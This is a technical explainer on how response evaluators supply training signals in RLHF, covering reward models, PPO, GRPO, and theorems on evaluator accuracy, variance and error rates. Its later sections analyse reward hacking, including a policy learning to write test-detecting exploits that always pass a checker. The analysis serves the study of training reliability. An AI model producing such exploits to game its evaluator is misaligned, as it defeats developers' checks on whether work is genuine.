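# Response Evaluators as Training Signals in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

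## How a score for a response becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgments of their responses. An evaluator scores a response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers first tried the method on simulated control problems and Atari games, where people can tell which of two short clips looks better even if they can't write a formula for good play. OpenAI then applied it to text, first for summaries and later for general instructions, and it became widely known when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Developers now treat it as one stage of post-training, the work they do on a model after it has learned to predict ordinary text.

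The method suits qualities that people can recognize more easily than they can specify, such as tact or clarity. The training algorithm has access to these qualities only through a numerical score, so anything the score doesn't reflect has no effect on the update.

### The loop

Each pass through the loop starts with a prompt from a training set. The language model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, samples one or more responses to it. The evaluator scores them, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters according to the scores, and the adjusted model samples the next batch. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes runs of thousands or even millions of batches. Because each batch comes from the latest version of the model, the text the evaluator scores keeps changing as training proceeds.

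*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern for chat models. OpenAI used three sets of prompts. For about 13,000 prompts, people wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For 33,000 prompts, people ranked several responses, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The last 31,000 prompts had no human labels and were used for reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying every score. Human feedback in RLHF therefore usually reaches the policy indirectly, through the reward model.

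The step from score to parameter change rests on a short piece of calculus. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the score. The quantity to maximize is the expected score, the sum of π(y|x) · R(x, y) over every possible response. Nobody can enumerate that sum. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and with this identity Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, turn the gradient of the sum into an average that sampling can estimate:

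gradient of expected score = average over sampled responses of R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely, and the score sets how far to move along it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and log π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so the update acts on every token of the response. The formula doesn't use the gradient of R, so the evaluator can be a person, another neural network or a ten-line program, and the algorithm treats its output the same way.

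Raw scores work poorly as multipliers. If all scores are positive, training raises the probability of every sampled response, and the model improves only because good responses get a larger increase. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt. The difference, called the advantage, makes the response's tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the noise in the gradient. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one.

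### Kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | A prompt and one or more responses | A choice, a ranking, or a rating such as 1 to 7 |
| Scalar reward model | A prompt and one finished response | One number |
| Language-model judge | A prompt, instructions or a rubric, and one or more responses | A written critique, then a score or verdict |
| Automatic checker | A response and a reference answer or set of tests | Pass or fail, usually 1 or 0 |
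| Outcome reward model | A prompt and a response | At each token, a probability that the final answer is correct |
| Process reward model | A prompt and a response divided into steps | At the end of each step, a score for that step |

For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. People read too slowly to score fresh samples at every training step, so developers train a reward model on their choices. They usually build a scalar reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for its policy with 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

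A language-model judge writes text before it gives a score. In the common pairwise form, developers prompt an existing model with a question, two answers and instructions on what to look for. The model writes a short explanation, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. This form is poorly suited to training that samples many responses per prompt. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *CE-RM* that every pair must be compared and the results converted into individual scores, with a method such as the Elo ratings used in chess. Eight responses require 28 comparisons, but only eight passes if the judge scores each response separately.

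Hu and colleagues' own judge scores one response at a time. It first writes a list of criteria from the prompt alone, so it applies the same standard to every response to that prompt. For each response, it then writes an analysis with a sub-score for every criterion and an overall score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Finer steps, such as 0.1, often gave scores with little connection to the evidence in the analysis. In tests with Qwen3-Max on three benchmarks with two, four and six responses per prompt, shared criteria beat direct scoring by 0.6, 3.1 and 3.2 percentage points, respectively. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a benefit that grows with the number of responses, though the benchmarks also differ in their tasks.

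Automatic checkers are much simpler. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a set-up in which a response scores 1 if its answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training with such checkers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The score involves no human opinion, but the rest of the loop is the same. Much of the recent work on how scores change models studies RLVR.

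The last two evaluators in the table are easy to confuse because they have similar names and both produce many numbers per response. Developers train an outcome reward model on finished solutions with a known result, copying the label "correct" or "incorrect" onto every token, so the model gets no direct information about which step went wrong. They train a process reward model on labels for individual steps, typically −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct. Lambert notes that these step labels are based on whether the step is sound and don't necessarily indicate whether the solution is heading toward the right answer. A correct step of algebra can be labeled 1 even if it doesn't help solve the problem.

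### Learning a reward from comparisons

People compare responses more readily than they assign numbers to them, so the reward model has to recover numbers from comparisons. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has an underlying strength and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference in strength. Let y_w be the response that the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. Then

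P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and training minimizes the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the data. If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If it puts the chosen response two points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Large mistakes thus pull hardest on the parameters.

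Raters compare responses to the same prompt, and the loss depends only on the differences between those responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would therefore not change the loss, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not by itself show that the first response is better. OpenAI fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

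A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each InstructGPT ranking produced between 6 and 36. When the team shuffled these comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Keeping all comparisons from one prompt together solved the problem. The resulting reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

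The standard loss also does not account for how strongly a rater preferred one response over the other. Meta added a margin to the loss for its Llama 2 models, so that stronger preferences required larger gaps in scores, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains had shrunk, according to Lambert.

### The objective and the KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, developers could simply maximize its score. They rarely do so without restraint when people's preferences are the target, because the reward model only approximates the true reward, the quality that they actually want, and a policy that moves far enough can find responses that score well for bad reasons (reward hacking, which later experiments measure directly). The usual objective, in the notation of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, is

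maximize: expected r(x, y) − λ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the current policy writes, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts weight on text that the starting model found unlikely.

The coefficient λ sets how much a response's score is reduced for distance from the starting model. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the policy has become about 22,000 times more likely than the starting model to write a certain response. The logarithm of that ratio is 10, so the penalty is 0.5, and the response is worth writing only if the evaluator scores it at least half a point above alternatives with no penalty. The right value of λ depends on the evaluator. In the experiments of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), lowering the coefficient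 from 0.05 to 0.0325 helped runs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model but not runs with smaller ones. This one comparison is consistent with the idea that a policy can be optimized harder against a better evaluator. In RLVR, where a checker compares answers with a reference, many developers have removed the penalty entirely.

Some methods use preferences without an evaluator in the loop. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, which has the same objective as RLHF but takes gradient steps on the policy directly from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. It uses no separate reward model, and its basic form doesn't sample or score new responses during training. If an evaluator chose the preferred responses in the dataset, it still influences the result, but its errors are limited to those already in the dataset, whereas in RLHF the policy can produce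 new responses that the evaluator misjudges.

### PPO: a score at the end and a forecast at every token

The policy makes hundreds or thousands of choices in a response, one per token, but the evaluator returns a single number for the whole response. The training algorithm therefore has to divide the credit among the tokens. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, treats writing as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far (the prefix), the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added.

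In Shen and colleagues' formula, each token's reward includes a KL penalty, which is −λ times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The last token's reward also includes the evaluator's score, which earlier tokens do not receive directly.

A second network, the value function or critic, spreads the score backward. For each prefix it estimates the reward still to come if the current policy writes the rest. Call the estimate after t tokens V(t), and the token's own reward r(t). The surprise at token t is

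δ(t) = r(t) + V(t) − V(t−1)

with the value after the last token set to zero. If a token raises the forecast, its δ is positive. PPO combines these surprises into an advantage by working backward from the end, with A(t) = δ(t) + κ · A(t+1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses.

In a made-up example without KL terms, a three-token response gets a final score of 1. The critic's expected score is 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 after it and 0.3 after the second, so the surprises are +0.2, −0.4 and +0.7. With κ at 0, these are also the advantages, and training makes the second token less likely even though the response ended well. With κ at 1, each advantage is the final score minus the forecast before that token. The advantages are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, and all three tokens become more likely. Low values of κ rely on the critic's forecasts, which may be wrong, while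 high values rely on the outcome of this one response, which may have been luck.

PPO also limits how far a score can move the model in one batch. It usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, so after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. PPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a band around 1. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it is 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it. If the token has become less likely instead, the full correction still applies. These limits reduce the damage an evaluator's mistake can do in one batch, but the damage accumulates if the mistake is repeated over thousands of batches.

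The reward model scores a finished response and stays fixed during reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the eventual score from an unfinished response, and it has to be updated throughout training because the policy keeps changing. Despite these differences, OpenAI started InstructGPT's critic from a copy of the reward model, and the experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* did the same, which suggests that a reward model contains at least some usable information about partial text. Training a critic adds a lot of computation because it is another large network, often about as large as the policy, though InstructGPT's critic had 6 billion parameters while its largest policy had 175 billion. The critic's predictions can also become unreliable when the scores are sparse or only pass/fail.

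### GRPO: a comparison within a group

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic, for its mathematical model DeepSeekMath. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses, and their mean score serves as the baseline. A response's advantage is its score minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the deviations from it are −2, 0, 0 and 2. Their squares average 2, so the standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. Dividing gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Every token of the first response gets −1.41 and every token of the last gets +1.41. The two middling responses push the model in neither direction, apart from any KL term, which GRPO charges separately in the objective instead of folding it into the token rewards. (An implementation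 that divides by the group size minus one when it computes the standard deviation would get ±1.22.)

Because of this division, the advantages would be exactly the same if the four scores were 5.9, 6, 6 and 6.1. A difference that the evaluator can barely detect, and that may be noise, therefore moves the model as much as a gap of four points. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a related method, compares each response's score with the average of the others and skips the division. It would give the top response +2.67 in the first case and +0.13 in the second. GRPO also discards the absolute level of the scores, so four poor responses and four excellent ones get the same advantages if the gaps between their scores match. This at least makes the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model harmless.

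With a pass/fail checker, a response's advantage depends only on whether it passes and on the share q of responses that pass. A passing response gets √((1 − q)/q) and a failing one gets −√(q/(1 − q)). When one response in four passes, it gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so training strongly reinforces rare successes. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the scores provide no training signal for that prompt.

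*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) states that the advantage is constant across all tokens in a response. A sound argument that ends in an arithmetic slip therefore gets the same negative advantage on every token. If the sound opening also occurs in responses that pass, the positive and negative updates to it partly cancel over many samples, while the slip, which occurs mostly in failures, is still discouraged overall. The method works on average, but the signal from any one batch is noisy, and the noise gets worse as responses grow longer.

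Implementations differ in how much weight they give each token. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, then over responses. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 900, a token in the short one counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. Many libraries now average over all tokens in the group, as *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes, so each token counts the same. This changes how much a token contributes but not its advantage.

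### Three moments at which an evaluator can score

In all the examples so far, the evaluator scores the response once it is complete. It could also score earlier or later, and the timing determines what it has to guess. Suppose a user asks for a script that cleans up a customer database. While the policy is still writing, the evaluator has only the prefix, so it must judge the lines written so far and also predict, explicitly or implicitly, how the policy will continue. Once the script is finished, the evaluator must still predict what it will do. After someone has run the script, the evaluator can inspect the database, but it must still work out how much the script contributed to the result, which may owe as much to the user's data or to luck.

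A checker that runs tests on finished code falls between the second and third moments. It detects real consequences, but only those its tests trigger.

Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's labelers had to mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the team dropped this label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The labelers instead answered narrower questions as proxies for harm, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. They could answer these more reliably because they only had to read the text.

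Process reward models make it easy to confuse early scoring with fine-grained scoring. Scoring is early if it happens before the rest of the response is written, so that the score can still change what comes next. It is fine-grained if one response receives several scores. GRPO with step scores is fine-grained but not early. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a procedure in which the policy finishes its whole group of responses before the evaluator scores the steps of each. The algorithm then normalizes those scores and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end. If a response has three steps with normalized scores of +1, −1 and +0.5, tokens in the first step get +0.5, those in the second −0.5 and those in the third +0.5. Credit now varies within the response, but the scores came too late to prevent the bad second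 step. Scoring can also be early without being fine-grained, as when an evaluator gives a half-written response a single score that determines whether to abandon it.

Lambert lists two uses for a process reward model, scoring a completed chain of reasoning and pruning weak branches while the policy is still generating. The same model can do both because, in its standard form, it bases each step's score only on the prompt and the steps up to that point, so later steps don't affect the score. Unlike this model, a person or a language-model judge marking the steps of a finished solution can use a later step to discover that an earlier one was wrong.

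## Mathematical results on how good an evaluator must be

Developers usually summarize an evaluator's quality as pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks as the true reward does. Proofs about simplified versions of training show that this measure omits properties of the evaluator that affect training. It doesn't capture the size of the gaps between scores, which affects how fast the policy changes. For a pass/fail evaluator, it combines responses wrongly passed and responses wrongly failed, and the balance between the two determines whether training helps or harms. It is also an average over some collection of responses, whereas training shifts the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, which may include the evaluator's worst mistakes.

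### Reward variance and the speed of training

Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of an evaluator's scores over the responses the current policy generates for a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses, so it measures how far apart the evaluator scores the responses the policy is likely to produce. Accuracy depends only on how the evaluator ranks responses, so an evaluator can rank every response correctly and still give almost the same score to everything the policy generates.

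An evaluator that gives nearly the same score to every likely response provides very little gradient, because those responses all have advantages close to zero. Unlikely responses may score very differently, but they add little to the gradient because the policy rarely writes them.

A small gradient at the start would matter less if it could grow quickly, and the main theorem limits how quickly it can grow. Let t be the training time needed to raise the expected reward on some prompt by an amount γ. Then

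t ≥ C / (average reward variance at the start)^(1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts. Without a KL penalty, C is (1 − e^(−γ/9)) / (8L²M²), where L is the maximum response length and M is the largest sensitivity of the model's next-token scores to its parameters during that time. The cube root comes from a limit on the growth of the variance itself, which can rise no faster than 24L²M² times its own 4/3 power. A quantity under that limit stays small for a time proportional to the inverse cube root of its starting value. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum training time ten times longer.

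The bound applies to any reward, including the true reward, but it gives only a minimum training time. High variance doesn't guarantee fast training, and M could in theory grow enough to offset low variance. The bound is useful for showing how variance relates to training time, but it is too loose to predict how long a real run will take. With responses of up to 512 tokens, 8L² is already about two million.

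All of these theorems assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients, which average over every possible response, whereas real training uses a few samples. Apart from these assumptions, the time bound applies to any model that generates text token by token through a softmax, including ordinary language models. Two further theorems, which compare evaluators, also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every complete response to every prompt and so learns nothing about one response from another. Razin and colleagues use it because they have to prove that a policy learns quickly with some evaluators, and upper limits on training time are much harder to prove for neural networks.

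One of the tabular theorems shows that an evaluator's accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast the true reward rises. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate evaluator under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by γ, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises fast. The accurate evaluator ranks responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good response and ranks the other pairs backward, so with N possible responses it gets at most 2/N of the pairs right. The rise is only relatively fast, since the upper limit on the time it takes grows in inverse proportion to the starting probability of that good response. The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accurate evaluators are bad for training.

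The other tabular theorem shows that no single ranking of evaluators is right for every policy. Take two good responses, u and v. One evaluator gives 1 to u and −1 to everything else, and another gives 1 to v and −1 to everything else. A policy that often writes u but almost never v learns quickly from the first evaluator. It learns almost nothing from the second, which gives it −1 nearly every time. The second evaluator is better for a policy that often writes v but almost never u. All the policies in the theorem start with the same expected true reward, so the difference doesn't come from one being more capable. The proof uses extreme evaluators, so it doesn't establish how often the ranking of real evaluators changes between policies. Razin and colleagues address that question with training runs that use public reward models.

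### A worked example

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt equally often, with true rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The table compares three evaluators. The last two columns show how fast the expected true reward initially rises, relative to evaluator A, for a tabular policy with exact gradients.

| Evaluator | Scores, worst response to best | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Starting speed, raw scores | Starting speed, GRPO |
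|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 5 of 6 | 0.085 | 22 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 | 5 of 6 | 0.085 | 20 | 0.77 |

All three also give −1 to a fifth, terrible response that the policy writes about once in a million samples. Most of A's range separates this response from the other four, a distinction that almost never matters for the policy's samples. A's smaller spread among those four therefore can't be fixed by rescaling. Multiplying A's scores by 26 to match B's spread would put the fifth response about 39 points below the rest, far outside the range of −1 to 1 that the theorems assume.

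B's variance is 680 times A's. If the other constants are equal, the general bound gives a minimum training time 8.8 times longer for A than for B. The bound for tabular policies, which uses an inverse square root, gives a minimum 26 times longer. B's actual starting speed is 22 times A's, even though B misranks a pair.

B's mistake does no lasting harm because B still gives the best response the highest score. C has the same accuracy and variance as B but misranks the top two responses. Training with C also starts far faster than with A, but a long run without a KL penalty would settle on the second-best response, with a true reward of 2/3, while A would eventually lead to the best. Accuracy and variance don't measure whether a mistake is at the top of the ranking. Razin and colleagues similarly qualify their claim, noting that a less accurate evaluator can give better results in the short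 runs common in practice because it moves the policy faster, but that accurate ones are usually less prone to reward hacking if training continues.

In best-of-N sampling, a developer samples N responses and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest, with no training. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them, so a perfectly accurate evaluator such as A is always optimal.

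With a KL penalty, small gaps between scores also change the policy that training ends with. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/λ). If λ is 0.05, training on A's raw scores can make the best response only 1.8 times as likely as the worst (33% against 18%), however long training runs. With B, the ratio is about nine million. A developer using A would need a much lower λ to get a similar effect.

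### What GRPO's normalization changes

GRPO largely removes the difference in speed by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example, if the four responses appear equally often in a group, A's advantages become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and B's become −1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and +1.37. The updates are about the same size, and the policy learns slightly faster from A's scores because they rank the responses correctly. GRPO does not divide its KL term, so the division also makes A's scores larger relative to the KL penalty.

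Two analyses explain the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of rewards when answers are graded pass/fail. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that an idealized GRPO maximizes an increasing function of q, the probability of a correct answer. Dividing the gradient of q by the standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)), gives the gradient of 2 · arcsin(√q). The best policy for a single prompt therefore stays the same, but the relative weight of different prompts changes. A small gain in q counts about five times as much on a prompt that the policy passes 1% of the time as on one it passes half the time. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size that is larger where reward variance is low. Its analysis uses a simplified log-linear policy and questions with exactly one correct answer.

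Larger steps also enlarge noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies failures in the training of AI agents, derives a lower bound on the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt. Other things being equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the product of the reward variance and the number of sampled responses. This matters for noise that doesn't shrink along with the gaps between scores. In the example, chance variation in which responses the policy samples isn't noise of that kind, because A and B have nearly the same normalized advantages and the variation affects both about equally.

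Random error in the scores, however, would affect A much more than B. Suppose a language-model judge's scores for the same response vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise variance would be 0.0004, about three times the variance of A's scores, so roughly three quarters of the variation that GRPO amplifies would be noise. For B, the share would be about half a percent. A would also no longer be perfectly accurate. If the noise is normally distributed, A would rank neighboring responses correctly only 64% of the time. Razin and colleagues raise a related concern about multiplying all scores by a constant, because sampled gradients may be mostly noise when the variance is low. They suggest training reward models to put larger margins between responses, but how best to raise the variance is still an open question.

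Normalization also can't create score differences in a group where every response scores the same. If a policy writes response v once in a million samples, a group of eight will contain it about once in 125,000 groups. An evaluator that rewards only v gives every other group identical scores and therefore zero advantages. Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so score differences much smaller than that constant stay small after normalization.

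The claim that training with a perfectly accurate evaluator can be arbitrarily slow thus depends on using raw scores, and GRPO weakens the claim considerably when the scores have no noise. An evaluator's usefulness still depends on the policy, because under either algorithm its scores for the responses that the policy actually writes must differ by more than its random error.

### A law of motion for pass/fail evaluators

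A pass/fail evaluator's two scores always differ by 1, and its quality depends on how often it passes good and bad responses. Youden's index J is the share of good responses it passes minus the share of bad responses it passes. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for one that passes both kinds equally often, and negative for one that passes bad responses more often than good ones. J can differ sharply from accuracy. If 99% of responses are bad, an evaluator that fails every response is 99% accurate, but its J is 0 and the policy learns nothing from it.

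Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to describe how GRPO changes the share p of bad responses to a prompt. They first reduce the policy to a choice between "good" and "bad", controlled by a single number z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A small increase in z raises the log-probability of a bad response at the rate 1 − p and lowers that of a good one at the rate p. Let f(good) and f(bad) be the average advantages of the two kinds. Weighting each kind by its frequency gives an average change in z proportional to

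p(1 − p) · (f(bad) − f(good))

The share p itself changes with z at the rate p(1 − p), which contributes the same factor again. The remaining step is to find the gap between GRPO's advantages. The mean score cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other, which leaves the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation, σ(p). Good responses have an average score equal to their pass rate, and so do bad ones, so f(good) − f(bad) = J/σ(p). Putting the pieces together gives

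dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The standard deviation is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), and q is the overall pass rate, (1 − p) times the pass rate of good responses plus p times the pass rate of bad ones.

When p lies strictly between 0 and 1, everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J > 0, bad responses decline toward zero.
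- If J = 0, the policy has no average tendency to improve or get worse.
- If J < 0, bad responses spread until they are all that the policy writes.

Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as J stays positive. If the policy never writes a good response, p stays at 1 even with a perfect evaluator, because training has nothing to reinforce.

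The derivation assumes very large groups, small steps and prompts that don't affect one another. It also assumes one probability of passing for all good responses and another for all bad ones. Smaller groups add random fluctuations, whose size is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. PPO-style clipping doesn't change the main term when the steps are small enough.

Take an evaluator that passes 90% of good responses and 30% of bad ones, so J is 0.6. When half of the responses are bad, the overall pass rate is 60% and σ is √0.24, or 0.49. J/σ is then 1.22. For an error-free evaluator it would be 1/0.5, or 2, so learning runs at about 61% of the error-free speed. The ratio changes with p:

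| Share of bad responses | Overall pass rate | Speed relative to an error-free evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30.6% | 13% |
| 90% | 36% | 38% |
| 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 10% | 84% | 49% |
| 1% | 89.4% | 19% |

At the top of the table, only 3% of the responses that pass are good. The policy still improves on average, because a good response is three times as likely to pass as a bad one. But with a small group, chance could easily hide this advantage for many updates.

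Rad and colleagues estimate that errors multiply the number of training steps by about 1/J, which would be 1.67 here. That is close to the exact figure of 1.63 at p = 0.5 but much too low when nearly all responses are good or bad. With an error-free evaluator, GRPO's normalization helps at both extremes. When almost everything passes, for example, a failure is rare and gets a large negative advantage. But if the evaluator also fails 10% of good responses, false failures outnumber the few real ones. In the long run, p then falls in proportion to 1/t, compared with 1/t² for an evaluator that never fails a good response. This suggests that false failures are especially harmful late in training, when developers are trying to remove the last errors.

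The model extends to several kinds of good and bad response, such as different methods of solving a math problem. A positive J still favors good methods over bad ones, but the good method that was most common at the start gradually displaces the other good ones, even if the evaluator treats them all alike. The remaining bad responses spread evenly across the bad methods. Learning is slower when responses are more varied. With ten equally common good methods and ten equally common bad ones, p falls a tenth as fast as with one of each.

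### When errors occur together

J measures how often an evaluator is wrong, but not whether its mistakes occur together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) analyzes the case where the evaluator makes the same mistake on a whole GRPO group. Reversing every verdict in a group changes the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability 0.2, the advantages average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times their correct values.

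Now suppose the evaluator makes two independent decisions for each group. With probability 0.2 it fails all the good responses, and with probability 0.2 it passes all the bad ones. If it makes neither mistake, which happens 64% of the time, the advantages are correct. If it makes both, which happens 4% of the time, they are reversed. In the other 32% of cases, every response gets the same verdict, so the group has no effect. The average is again 0.6 times the correct advantages, matching J, but the variance around that average is half as large as with complete reversals. Two evaluators with the same error rates can therefore move the policy in the same average direction with different amounts of noise.

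The balance between the two kinds of error also matters less in this setting. Swapping their probabilities leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, whereas in Rad and colleagues' model, where errors occur independently for each response, swapping them changes the speed at most values of p. Plesner and colleagues also warn that clipping can break the simple scaling of the average update. Their warning is compatible with Rad and colleagues' result, which applies only when steps are small compared with the clipping band.

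Developers who know the two error rates can try to correct for them by subtracting the pass rate of bad responses from each score and dividing by J. Good responses then average 1 and bad ones average 0. But this correction has no effect under GRPO if J is positive and the error rates are the same for the whole group, because GRPO's normalization cancels shifts and positive rescaling. Plesner and colleagues mention a correction by Mansouri and colleagues (2025) that acts on the gradient instead, but they don't test it in their experiments.

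### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The most important assumption in the J model is that every bad response has the same chance of passing. Real evaluators pass some kinds of bad response more often than others. For example, a program that detects the tests and prints the expected outputs may pass every time, while an ordinary faulty program usually fails. The policy can learn to produce the kinds that pass.

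Suppose that half of a policy's responses are good and pass 90% of the time. One response in a thousand is an exploit that always passes, and the remaining bad responses pass 30% of the time. At the start, bad responses pass 30.1% of the time on average, so J is still about 0.6. But the exploit has a higher expected score than a good response. As ordinary bad responses disappear, exploits make up a growing share of the bad ones, so the average pass rate of bad responses approaches 100% and J approaches 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the policy would end up writing only exploits.

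This could take a long time, because a softmax policy's update to each kind of response is weighted by that response's probability. While the exploit is rare, it gains slowly and good responses gain quickly, so the true success rate would rise at first and fall much later. A developer who measured J before training or early in the run would have no warning of the fall.

Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may drift as the policy changes. Their equation still gives the direction of learning at any moment if one uses the current J, but their prediction about the end of training no longer follows, because it requires J to remain positive throughout. Plesner and colleagues likewise state that their controlled errors, which are drawn afresh each time a prompt comes up, don't represent persistent blind spots. Tolerance of random mistakes is therefore weak evidence of tolerance of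 systematic ones, even at the same measured error rate.

### Low average error and high regret

The blind-spot problem also affects evaluators that give numerical scores. Regret is the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the one that training produces. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. It also proves that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have an error that low and still lead to high regret.

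An evaluator can have a low average error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1 and the evaluator is exactly right about every response except one, which has a true reward of −1 but gets a score of 1. If that response makes up one in a thousand responses in the test data, the average error is only 0.002 and the pairwise accuracy is about 99.8%. But if the best response has a true reward of 0.9, a policy that fully maximizes the evaluator's score writes only the misjudged response, and its regret is 1.9 out of a possible 2.

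A guarantee of low regret has to limit the evaluator's error on every response the policy could choose. If no score is off by more than e, regret can't exceed 2e, because at worst the evaluator underrates the best response by e and overrates the chosen one by e. An average error of ε on the test data limits the error on a response with probability d to ε/d, so regret is at most 2ε divided by the probability of the rarest response. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token responses. The rarest therefore has a probability of at most 10^−47, and no measured average error could be low enough to make this bound useful.

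Fluri and colleagues find that the mismatch between error and regret can persist even with a KL penalty. The formula for the optimal penalized policy suggests why. Suppose a bad response mistakenly scores 1 point above all the others. With a penalty weight λ of 0.05, training to the optimum multiplies its odds against them by e^20, or about 485 million. The response remains rare only if its starting probability is far below one in 485 million.

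A low starting probability gives an overrated response only weak protection from being amplified, because the penalty needed to hold it back depends on the logarithm of that probability. To keep the response from dominating, the penalty weight λ must be larger than roughly the size of the overrating divided by ln(1/d), where d is the response's starting probability. For an overrating of 1 point, that threshold is 0.14 if the response starts at one in a thousand and 0.07 if it starts at one in a million. The same penalty also holds back real improvements. With λ at 0.14, if a response deserves a score 0.3 points higher than the others, its probability relative to theirs grows only about eight or nine times.

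These worst-case arguments show that an evaluator's good average score on a test set can't rule out a disastrous policy. They don't show how often training finds the responses that lead to such a policy, and a short run with few samples might never find them.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

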